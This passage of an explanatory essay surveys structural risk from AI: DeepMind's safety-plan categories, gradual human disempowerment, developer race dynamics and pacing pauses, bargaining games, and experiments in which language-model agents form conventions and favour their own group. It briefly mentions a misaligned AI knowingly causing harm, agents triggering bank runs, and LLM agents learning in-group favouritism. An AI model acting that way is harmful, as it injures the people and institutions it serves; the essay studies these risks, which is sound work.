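Six years later, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made structural risk one of four areas in a safety plan. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), discusses how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), focusing on systems that at least match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Dafoe, who had joined the company by then, is a co-author.

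| Area | What happens | Main driver |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the AI to cause harm | A hostile user |
| Misalignment | The AI knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend | A hostile AI |
| Mistakes | The AI causes harm without knowing it | A complicated world |
| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm | Incentives, culture and similar forces |

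Under their definition, a harm is structural if it arises from such interactions and could not have been prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developer intends) or one system's safety controls. This extends the 2019 test from people to machines. Suppose a thousand AI agents each manage one customer's savings, and all of them withdraw money from the same bank on the same morning. Each agent does what its customer wants, and making one of them more cautious would not save the bank.

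An overview in the same paper describes structural risks more loosely, as cases where "no single agent is at fault". A case can fit one description but not the other, as with the driver who knowingly blocks a junction in a jam that would have formed anyway. Shah and colleagues also say that their four areas overlap and don't cover every risk. The Uber crash, for instance, could be partly a mistake and partly structural.

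Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them outside the scope of their paper. They say that the category is much bigger than the others and that each risk in it often needs its own approach. Structural risks are also harder for a developer to address, because reducing them often takes new norms or institutions. Some technical work may still help. For example, if developers can reliably train models to meet any given target, governments can regulate how models behave even when the rules are imprecise. Shah and colleagues also want wider agreement on safety standards, to prevent competition from causing a "race to the bottom".

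This choice is reasonable for a technical paper and almost follows from the definition, since a risk that one developer could remove by changing its own system would not count as structural. But it means that a leading developer's detailed safety plan covers the dangers the developer can work on alone and mostly leaves those created by competition to others.

### Feedback loops

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) defines structural risk more broadly, as the dynamics that arise when advanced AI enters society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. It divides structural risk into three categories and does not use a counterfactual test.

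In the first, "antecedent structural causes", an existing feature of society makes AI more dangerous. Kilian's example is software developers' custom of publishing their work for anyone to use. This custom has done a lot of good, but once a developer has released a powerful model in full, other people can remove its safeguards with a little extra training, and the developer cannot recall it if someone finds a dangerous flaw.

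In the second, "antecedent AI system causes", the technology comes first and changes society. Kilian includes recommendation algorithms that push users towards more extreme content, and AI tools that let people without much expertise design weapons. He also includes the threat to nuclear deterrence, which might arise even if a state only suspects that a rival can find its weapons.

The third category, "deleterious feedback loops", covers cases where the two kinds of cause reinforce each other. Companies that want to stay ahead may release models sooner and test them less. Governments invest in AI for national security, which gives the companies more reason to hurry. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the army, increased American distrust. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which led to a black market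 and encouraged China to develop its own chips faster. American officials could easily see that as a reason for further restrictions, and each side can regard its own steps as defensive.

Kilian's first two categories correspond to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's two questions, so the feedback loop is his main addition. It explains how a race can speed up even if nobody becomes more reckless. Kilian admits that deciding which cause came first is a chicken-and-egg problem. Some of his evidence is thin, especially on social media, where he relies on what is "widely believed" about its role in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election. He also thinks most risks from AI have structural causes somewhere behind them, and if he is right, calling a risk structural does little to distinguish it from other risks.

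### Gradual disempowerment

The most developed account of a structural catastrophe is Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Many scenarios in AI safety involve a sudden takeover by a hostile system. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which no AI plots against anyone, and people still lose control because AI gradually replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Their argument has six claims:

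1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
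4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect each other, so a problem in one can make the others worse. A company can use its wealth to influence laws, for instance, and the new laws can make it wealthier.
6. If several systems go wrong together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and eventually even the means to survive.

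The second claim is the least familiar. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate how much being needed protects them, because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need its people.

Their simplest illustration is a cup of coffee. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it mostly to earn money, and the customer can pay for it mostly because she also does useful work. Nobody has to care about her for the system to serve her. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work instead, most of that money stops going to workers.

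Kulveit and colleagues describe several reasons why companies would make this change even if their managers disliked the result:

- A company that insists on close human oversight will be slower than its competitors and may eventually fail.
- Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train.
- Employers pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, with few equivalents for AI.
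- People stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace. If students stop training as translators, for example, employers will soon have to use AI translation whether or not they prefer it.

The shift from human staff to AI fits the counterfactual test much better than the Uber crash does. One company could keep all its staff, but if that made it less competitive, it would lose business to companies that did not, and the shift would continue.

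Suppose a country's total income is 100, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of capital, such as shares and land. Suppose AI then triples total income to 300 while wages fall to 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 10 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 290 |
| Wages as a share of the total | 60% | 3% |

To restore workers' previous income, the state would need to give them another 50, or about 17% of the income from capital. At unchanged prices, they could buy everything they used to. But they would have a fifth of the country's income instead of three-fifths, and businesses would have less reason to produce what they wanted. Restoring their original share would take a transfer of 170, or about 59% of the income from capital.

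Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be rich by today's standards but have less and less influence over the economy. In the absolute case, they cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Food might become unaffordable even if entertainment were almost free.

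"Gradual Disempowerment" makes parallel arguments about culture and the state. Harmful ideologies have always needed living people to spread them, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers. States have depended on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, described the protection this gives people in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, saying, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." AI could weaken that dependence. Countries that live on oil revenue suggest the possible effect, since their governments can often give the public less attention.

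The main evidence against the economic argument is that labour's share of income stayed stable through a century of new machines. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines replaced people only at particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left them to move into more complex work. AI may eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise take, in which case the historical record is a poor guide to its effects. The argument is much weaker if some valuable work continues to need people.

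### Could people live on shares or taxes?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson's main economic objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that income must still go to someone even if wages disappear. People would still own companies, land and other assets, and could have AI systems invest for them. As long as AI systems are not paid, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between them may push those wages down to the cost of running them, because more computers can quickly be built. If they earn more than that, governments can tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to people.

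Davidson does not find the result reassuring. Only a small fraction of people own much capital, so he expects economic power to become very concentrated. He objects only to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose that power.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated both parts of this objection. They accept that people might live on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income, but doubt that this would preserve their influence. If citizens depend on the state for their income, the state gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. Solving the economic problem this way therefore depends on the political system, which AI may be weakening at the same time. In the invented example, workers keep their share only if a government continues to collect 59% of capital income on behalf of people who no longer contribute much to its budget.

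The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital, such as shares, is not enough to keep power when technology is changing quickly. England's landed aristocrats had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. Owners also depend on a state to enforce their property rights. If people who live entirely on their savings lose them, they have no wages to help them recover.

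Many people could not buy the right shares in any case. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell points out that the returns from fast-growing private companies, especially AI start-ups, increasingly go to investors with special access rather than to ordinary pension savers. He concludes that under full automation, unless the rich became unusually generous, a global and steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. His argument supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth, but such a tax would make people's incomes depend even more on governments.

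Davidson's other challenge is that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If their AI systems are honest and do what they are told, those systems will warn them that they are about to lose control. Davidson thinks such a small group, dealing with each other repeatedly, could probably agree to stop. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though he describes his notes as very rough.

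The objection works against the conclusion that all humans would lose control, at least if AI systems do what their owners want. It works much less well against the conclusion that most people would, and Davidson finds the mechanism more convincing in that form. Elites might let everyone else lose power through markets and competition, without ever trying to seize it themselves.

### Does one developer's restraint matter?

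If competition drives the danger, a developer that slows down alone should achieve little. Many people inside the industry seem to agree. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories are well placed to know this pressure firsthand, but their statement does not measure its strength.

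Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a commercial race to the bottom could make the risks of AI worse, and that companies must improve their models more slowly. In his follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he puts more weight on choice, saying that the risks depend heavily on the decisions of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it.

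In the second essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, when it learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

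Anthropic will also try out waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require all leading companies to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

Two groups estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives results from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, studied artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not an independent check.

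| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | About 2 months for fully automated AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
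| 60-day wait | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians, and he thinks the estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low. Even so, a six-week delay seems to postpone dangerous capabilities by well under a tenth of that time. A 14-day wait gains more because it applies to every new model.

Lifland explains the 2–3 days by pointing out that Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The figure therefore doesn't prove that rivals cancel out one company's caution, since a company with no competitors could also gain very little time by postponing one stage of its work while carrying on with the rest. Gould and Bostock similarly explain that waiting periods have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

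Even if the pause barely delays dangerous capabilities, it could be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the model safer and harder to steal. But the estimates suggest why companies rarely pause alone. A six-week pause uses up a large part of a lead of a few months and gives the world perhaps three more days to prepare.

Others thought Anthropic had offered far too little. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had earlier described Amodei's proposal as slowing to about 50 km/h, but he changed that figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

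One company could also change what others do. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market forces push its competitors to adopt them. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

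Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but doubts the larger strategy. Anthropic can set an example from the front only by staying near it, which encourages its competitors to speed up too. He also notes that a company can lead on safety from second place. Amodei's evidence is an anecdote from someone with an interest in the answer. It also concerns practices that help a company recruit, which competitors have more reason to copy than a delay that shrinks their lead.

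Companies often revise their safety policies, and some versions have also taken competitors' behaviour into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly said that the company might lower its requirements if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

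In effect, these clauses let a developer apply the counterfactual test to itself. If the danger will exist whatever the developer does, its own caution seems to achieve less. That may be true for each company separately, but if several companies have such a clause, one careless release could give them all a reason to relax their safeguards. The clauses do at least make the competitive pressure visible, and OpenAI's conditions make it harder to use a competitor as an excuse.

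The effect of one developer's restraint remains uncertain. The forecasts suggest that a short pause by itself gains little time, but they do not address whether other companies would follow. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement, since the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

### Doubts about the category

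Some people in AI safety accept that competition can be dangerous but doubt that "structural risk" is a useful category. Clarke came to this view after a reader objected to a claim in the post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that the Uber crash could be seen as an accident with structural causes. The reader argued that the engineers must have known that switching off the brake would probably make the car less safe, so they had chosen to put the car's image ahead of its safety.

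Clarke agreed, and saw little use in sorting harms by whether they came mostly from incompetence, malice or incentives, because it was unclear what "mostly" would mean. A commenter in the same discussion recommended a legal scale instead, running from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. The engineers might count as reckless on that scale, whatever pressure they were under.

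The counterfactual test is whether one change would have prevented the harm, which avoids the word "mostly". But the answer depends on how one describes the harm. Leaving the brake on would probably have prevented that particular death, but it might have done little about the general risk that companies under pressure would test unsafe cars. People who use the test therefore need to say whether they mean a single event or a pattern. Davidson, whose view of gradual disempowerment is close to Clarke's, sees it more as a useful way of thinking about misaligned AI and concentrated power than as a separate danger.

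Another doubt is about evidence. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, studied 177,436 tools that let AI agents do things such as search the web, edit files or send money. He describes several structural risks from using agents on a large scale. Agents built on similar models may all act the same way at once, flood emergency phone lines or cause a bank run by withdrawing money together. But he says these risks are "mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised".

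That remark comes from Stein's review of the risks, and it applies only to AI agents, not to the Uber crash or to competition between developers. His data cover which tools exist and how often people download them, so they could not show whether structural harm had occurred. But they do show that the conditions for such harm are becoming more common. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that let agents change things directly, instead of only reading or analysing them, rose from 27% to 65% of use.

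## Are the underlying mechanisms the same?

A tenant in Sandy's city who refuses to pay three months' rent as a deposit loses the flat, and an AI developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. In both cases, people may dislike the pattern of behaviour, but they keep to it because anyone who broke with it alone would be worse off. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, call such a pattern an equilibrium. That suggests a single mechanism behind both kinds of harm. Two small games with invented numbers show how similar the two cases are.

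### A race and a bargain

In the first game, two developers each choose between building AI carefully and building it fast. The first number in each cell is what the first developer gets, and the second is what its rival gets.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| First developer is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First developer is fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival is careful, the first developer gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If the rival goes fast, the first developer gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Going fast is better either way, and the rival faces the same payoffs. Both therefore go fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

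In the second game, two groups, the Reds and the Greens, divide 10 units of something valuable. Each side names the share it wants. If the demands add up to 10 or less, both sides get what they asked for; otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose Reds customarily ask for 6 and Greens for 4.

| What changes | Reds get | Greens get |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 |
| Greens alone ask for 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens alone ask for 3 | 6 | 3 |
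| Reds alone ask for 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Reds alone ask for 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Both ask for 5 | 5 | 5 |

Neither side can gain by changing its demand alone, so the 6–4 split is an equilibrium. It also wastes nothing, because the shares add up to 10. Splits of 5–5 and 7–3 would be just as stable. Nothing in the rules favours the Reds, but once everyone expects 6–4, a Green who asks for more than 4 gets nothing.

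Both outcomes pass Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test for a structural harm. If one developer became careful, its rival would still be building fast, and one reckless system might be enough to cause a disaster. In the bargain, neither side can get the Greens more than 4 by changing its own demand alone. If the Reds lower their demand to 5, the Greens still get the 4 they asked for, and one unit goes unclaimed.

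But only the race allows a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. If both developers become careful, each gains 1. If the Reds and Greens move from a 6–4 split to an even one, the Greens gain 1 and the Reds lose 1. The 6–4 split wastes nothing, so anything the Greens gain must come from the Reds, and the Greens could compensate them only by giving the extra unit back.

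The two games also differ in who could end the pattern. Each developer has a reason to want mutual caution but cannot bring it about alone, because fast remains its rival's best reply even to a developer that has firmly committed to care. The Reds as a group could bring about equality by themselves, though they have no selfish reason to do so. If they all announced that they would ask for 5 from now on, the Greens' best reply would be to ask for 5 too. One Red acting alone changes little, since Greens would keep meeting demands of 6 from all the others. Whether the unequal bargain counts as structural therefore depends partly on whether a whole group, or an organisation that speaks for it, can count as one agent.

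### Where the contrast breaks down

These results depend on the numbers, and not every race is a prisoner's dilemma. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race between two companies in which unsafe development always pays more in the current round. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. There is also a prize, but the more often a company has chosen the unsafe option, the more likely it is to lose everything at the end, including its share of the prize.

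*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a race of this kind. In each round, two unsafe companies get 2 each and two safe ones get only 1 each. A company that is unsafe while its rival is safe gets 2.4, and the rival gets 0.6. Over nine rounds, with 50 each from the prize, two safe companies can expect 59 each. Two unsafe companies can expect 68 each if they avoid disaster. If *p* is the chance that a company which was always unsafe loses everything, mutual safety is better for both only when:

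59 > 68 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > about 13.2%

Below that level, the companies have no shared interest in slowing down, because mutual caution would make them both poorer. Their behaviour also depends on how large they believe the risk is. Two developers who put the danger at 5% will see nothing to gain from a joint pause, even if the true figure is 30%. In this game, the risk falls only on the company that takes it, so the payoffs leave out any harm to the public.

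A race can also have a likely winner. Suppose that in the first game one developer is well ahead, so that if both go fast it gets 3.5 and its rival gets 1.5. Going fast is still each developer's best choice, but the leader would now lose 0.5 from mutual caution, much as the Reds lose from equality. Unlike equality, though, mutual caution raises the total, from 5 to 6. The rival gains 1.5 from it and could give 1 to the leader, which would leave both better off than before, the leader with 4 and the rival with 2. So a race with a likely winner may still allow a deal that benefits both sides, if they can find something for the rival to give and a way to enforce the agreement.

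Other races may be driven by mistrust alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to build artificial superintelligence is not a prisoner's dilemma, because the technology is so dangerous that a state would be better off cooperating as long as the other state did too. In the first game, this would lower the payoff for going fast against a careful rival from 4 to, say, 2.5. Each side would then do best by matching the other, so there would be two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both go fast. Each side would race only because it feared that the other would.

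Like the bargain, this "trust dilemma" has more than one stable outcome, and people's expectations keep them in the one they have reached. But in a trust dilemma, everyone would gain by leaving the bad outcome. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats races to build more capable AI as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a "stag hunt", another name for a trust dilemma. In one of its scenarios, a defence minister has to decide whether to accept a limit on autonomous weapons, knowing that a country which presses ahead while its rival holds back will gain a decisive edge. Which game fits a real race depends on whether the side that presses ahead alone gains something worth having or mainly raises the chance of disaster.

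The contrast can also fail in the other direction, because some discrimination is bad for everyone. Suppose Reds and Greens sometimes mistake each other for members of their own group, from whom they ask for 5. Each side makes this mistake in one meeting out of five, independently of the other.

| What happens when a Red meets a Green | How often | Red gets | Green gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both recognise each other | 64% | 6 | 4 |
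| Only the Green is mistaken | 16% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the Red is mistaken | 16% | 5 | 4 |
| Both are mistaken | 4% | 5 | 5 |
| Average | | 4.84 | 3.40 |

An even split would give both groups more than this, so equality would be a Pareto improvement here. But the unequal custom would probably not last. A Red who recognises a Green can ask for 5 and be certain to get it, or ask for 6 and get an average of 4.8, because that demand fails one time in five. People who follow their own interests will tend to give up discrimination that leaves them worse off. Prejudiced people do not always follow their own interests, and an employer may keep rejecting the best applicants at the firm's expense. But then the game's payoffs no longer explain why the discrimination continues.

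### Why visible categories make unequal bargains last

Kofi Bright, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism*, use the same bargaining game to ask why race became so important in dividing work and rewards. "Racial capitalism" is the theory that racial hierarchy helps capitalism survive. African Marxists such as Harold Wolpe and Neville Alexander developed it, and Cedric Robinson later made it popular in the United States. Some of its defenders think racism mainly serves to justify inequality. Kofi Bright and colleagues add a more practical role for race, as a way for people to judge whom they can safely ask for more.

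In simulated populations without visible groups, people bargaining over 10 units usually learn to divide them equally. Two people who both ask for 6 get nothing, and two who both ask for 4 leave 2 units unclaimed, so 5 is the only request that works well when everyone makes it. Visible groups make an unequal division workable too, even if the label separating them meant nothing at the start. Reds can ask for 6 from Greens and Greens for 4 from Reds, while members of the same group ask each other for 5, and every bargain succeeds.

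In Kofi Bright and colleagues' version, agents divide a resource of 1 and can ask for a third, a half or two-thirds. There are two equal groups, with 20 or 40 agents in total. In each round, every agent bargains with every other and then compares results with one member of its own group. If the other agent did better, it may copy that agent's strategy:

chance of copying = (other agent's payoff − own payoff) / largest possible difference

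The model represents power by what an agent receives when a bargain fails. An employer with savings, for example, can withstand a failed negotiation better than a worker with none. Kofi Bright and colleagues varied this amount and how easily agents could change their labels, and averaged the results of 2,000 runs of each simulation.

When agents couldn't change labels, unequal customs emerged even if both groups got nothing from a failed bargain. These customs became more common when one group got more than the other from a failed bargain. Discrimination dropped sharply when agents had a 0.1% chance per round of picking a new label and strategy at random, and it dropped further when others could copy a successful change of label. When agents had a 1% chance of copying someone from the other group, including that person's label, discrimination between labels disappeared. In another simulation,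 members of the powerful group could identify the weaker group by either of two markers, one of them unreliable, and they tended to learn to use the reliable one.

Race suits this purpose because people can usually see it, inherit it from their parents and cannot easily change it. Kofi Bright and colleagues point to laws that preserved these features. European colonies often forbade racially dominated groups to wear the jewellery or clothes of more advantaged ones, and the American "one-drop rule" counted anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. Their evidence on inheritance is weaker than the rest because they built no new model for it and instead reinterpret the copying in their earlier simulations as one generation replacing another.

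The simulations show how an unequal custom can arise and last without anyone planning it, but they leave out most of what makes an economy capitalist, such as firms and the ownership of capital. The result should therefore hold for any society that divides things unequally. Kofi Bright and colleagues accept this, and imagine a society in which test scores play the role that race plays now. Children are sorted by a test that nobody can retake, employers can see the scores, and the scores depend on the parents' position.

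The model also assumes that the total stays the same however people divide it, which is why the favoured group must lose from equality in the model. Suppose instead that poor schooling keeps many Greens from doing skilled work, and that better schooling would raise the total from 10 to 12. An even split would then give each group 6, so the Greens would gain 2 and the Reds would lose nothing. Real inequality probably includes both kinds of case. The contrast with the race holds for the part of inequality that only moves a fixed amount from one group to another.

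### Conventions and bias among AI agents

Researchers have begun running comparable games with populations of AI agents. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, took 24 copies of a language model and repeatedly paired two of them at random. Each agent chose a letter from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions did not mention a wider population. With each of the four models tested, the whole group settled on a single letter, in three cases within about 15 rounds.

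Some letters won more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier rounds chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically no different from a coin toss. But whole populations favoured M because of how agents reacted to experience. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match its partner either time, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. By the third round M led by 56.3% to 43.7%, and it succeeded more often as more agents used it.

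So the individual agents were unbiased only in that they showed no preference before they had any experience. The uneven reaction to failure belongs to each agent, and the researchers found it by giving single agents different histories. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that testing models without a history can miss a bias, but weaker evidence for a bias that exists only in the group.

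Barrie and Törnberg (2025) criticised the experiment in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They described the game to 14 language models, and most recognised it as a coordination game and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents might therefore have been repeating what they had learned from published research. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models took it for a two-player game, and that knowing the game is not enough for an agent to work out which letter to choose. The second point is a convincing defence of the collective bias, but prior knowledge could still explain much of why the agents agreed at all.

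A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), found that interaction can strengthen a model's individual bias, override it or create a new one, depending on the size of the group. The original experiment shows how an arbitrary convention can take hold without anyone intending it, which is one part of structural injustice. It lacks the other part, a group that the convention disadvantages, because both letters earned the same reward and so M's win left no agent worse off.

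*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) simulates groups that treat each other badly, but its agents are much simpler than language models. 100 agents exchange yes-or-no opinions and track how much they trust each other. An agent trusts a speaker more after agreeing with it, and moves towards the opinions of speakers it trusts and away from those of speakers it distrusts.

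Caticha and colleagues gave each agent one of two meaningless labels and made some of the agents prejudiced. A prejudiced listener adds a fixed amount to its level of agreement with speakers who share its label and subtracts the same amount for the others. If the amount is 0.5 and the listener agrees with a speaker with the other label at a level of 0.3, it reacts as if the level were −0.2, so it trusts the speaker less even though they agree. The researchers tried 90,000 combinations of how strong and how common the prejudice was, running each twice.

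| Prejudice | What the population does |
|---|---|
| Absent or very rare | Splits into two hostile camps unrelated to the labels |
| Common, for one's own group | Trust and opinions both divide along the labels |
| Strong, for one's own group, but many agents lack it | Trust divides along the labels, but opinions do not |
| Common, for the other group | Agents distrust their own group, and no stable camps form |

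When every agent had a prejudice of 0.5, opinions followed the labels fairly closely, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. When half the agents had a prejudice of 1, the score was only 0.03, although the average prejudice was the same. Measuring an individual agent's prejudice is therefore not enough to predict how closely opinions will follow the labels without also knowing how common that level of prejudice is.

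The collective pattern emerges from the agents' interactions, but the researchers built the prejudice into the simulation. They used a language model only to check the rule for how agents change their minds, and did not run a population of language models. The rule correctly predicted the direction of 94.7% of 550 changes in opinion and 86.0% of 712 changes in trust. The simulated agents have no resources to divide, so an agent that others distrust does not lose a job or loan.

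*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) comes closer to the bargain between the Reds and the Greens. Chen placed language-model agents in small societies, usually of eight, with two arbitrarily named groups, and had them share out points for ten rounds. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions about how to divide ten points. The main tests covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

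Earlier studies had found that a group label alone makes such agents favour their own side, but the agents in those studies had nothing to lose. With GPT-4.1-mini, the label alone produced a bias of 6.23 points when agents could only give points away, but 1.84 when they could also keep some for themselves. In the second case, watching ten rounds of play added another 3.77 points. When Chen replaced the real history with a scripted one in which everyone shared equally, favouritism almost vanished in all fifteen OpenAI models. When the script showed an agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent also favoured the other side.

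The starting history can make a large difference. Without a scripted history, GPT-6 Astra's agents divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. After a scripted history of groups favouring their own members, they gave their own group 5.6 points more than the other. Claude Opus 5.5 mostly did not copy this kind of favouritism, and its gap was 0.83 points. Rephrasing the instructions removed the effect of history on some of the smaller models, and Chen makes the strong version of the claim only for nine of the stronger models.

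Chen's agents and the Greens keep unequal patterns going for different reasons. A Green settles for 4 because asking for 5 would bring nothing. In their final decisions, Chen's agents could have shared equally without risking a failed bargain, but they favoured their own group because they had seen others do so. An unequal custom can therefore survive through imitation as well as self-interest, so removing the penalty for breaking it may not end it.

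### Meanings, materials and history

Every game starts with players, options and payoffs defined in advance, and social theorists want to know where these come from. In Browne and McKeown's volume, the philosopher Sally Haslanger describes social life as a set of practices, or learned patterns of behaviour that let people coordinate over things they value or want to avoid. Shared meanings guide these practices, and the practices then change the material world to fit the meanings. For example, if people regard some edible plants as food, farmers grow them, shops sell them and cooks learn to prepare them. Over time, the distinction between food and other edible things seems natural.

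The bargaining game leaves out this process, because everyone in it already agrees on what there is to divide. If a society does not think of caring for a parent as work, a daughter who does it all day has no wage to negotiate, and her situation would not count as a bad bargain in the game. Haslanger thinks an unjust practice can distribute valuable things unfairly, but can also leave people without the means to recognise what is valuable.

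Haslanger gives three reasons why unjust structures last. People who depart too far from a practice become hard for others to understand. Practices give some people more power than others, sometimes including permission to use violence. And physical surroundings may get in the way of change, as when a teacher wants students to talk to each other but their desks are bolted to the floor in rows. The bargaining model includes a simple form of power, in what each side gets if a bargain fails, but it has nothing like the need to be understood or the limits set by physical surroundings.

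But Haslanger does not reject the modellers' explanation. She sees no need to assume that people are deeply selfish or hostile to outsiders, because injustice arises easily once groups divide work and one gains more bargaining power. People then have strong reasons to cooperate even on bad terms, which is close to what happens to the Greens.

In the same volume, the political theorist Alasia Nuti focuses more on the past. She distinguishes groups whose disadvantage continues an unjust history from groups that have no such history. Military veterans are her example of a group without one. Many struggle with illness, unemployment or homelessness because of slow benefit procedures, spending cuts and other decisions that were lawful and mostly not meant to harm them. Groups with an unjust history include those that the law once shut out of voting or decent work. Those laws are gone, but their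 effects continue through other means. For instance, colonisers described North Africans as lazy to justify paying them very little, and the stereotype persisted after colonial rule ended.

In the bargaining game, both kinds of group would get 4, whether the 6–4 split began with a coin toss or with slavery. Nuti argues that this difference in origin affects both the diagnosis and the remedy, partly because a remedy that ignores the history may repeat it.

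She also questions how people come to have a label. In Spike Lee's film *Bamboozled*, police kill the members of a militant Black rap group but only arrest one whom they see as white, although he shouts that he is Black. Nuti concludes that people belong to such a group only if someone with the authority to decide in that situation treats them as members. In Kofi Bright and colleagues' simulations, an agent that adopts a new label immediately gets the treatment that goes with it, whereas real people may change their clothes, accent or papers and find that an employer or a police officer still puts them in the old group.

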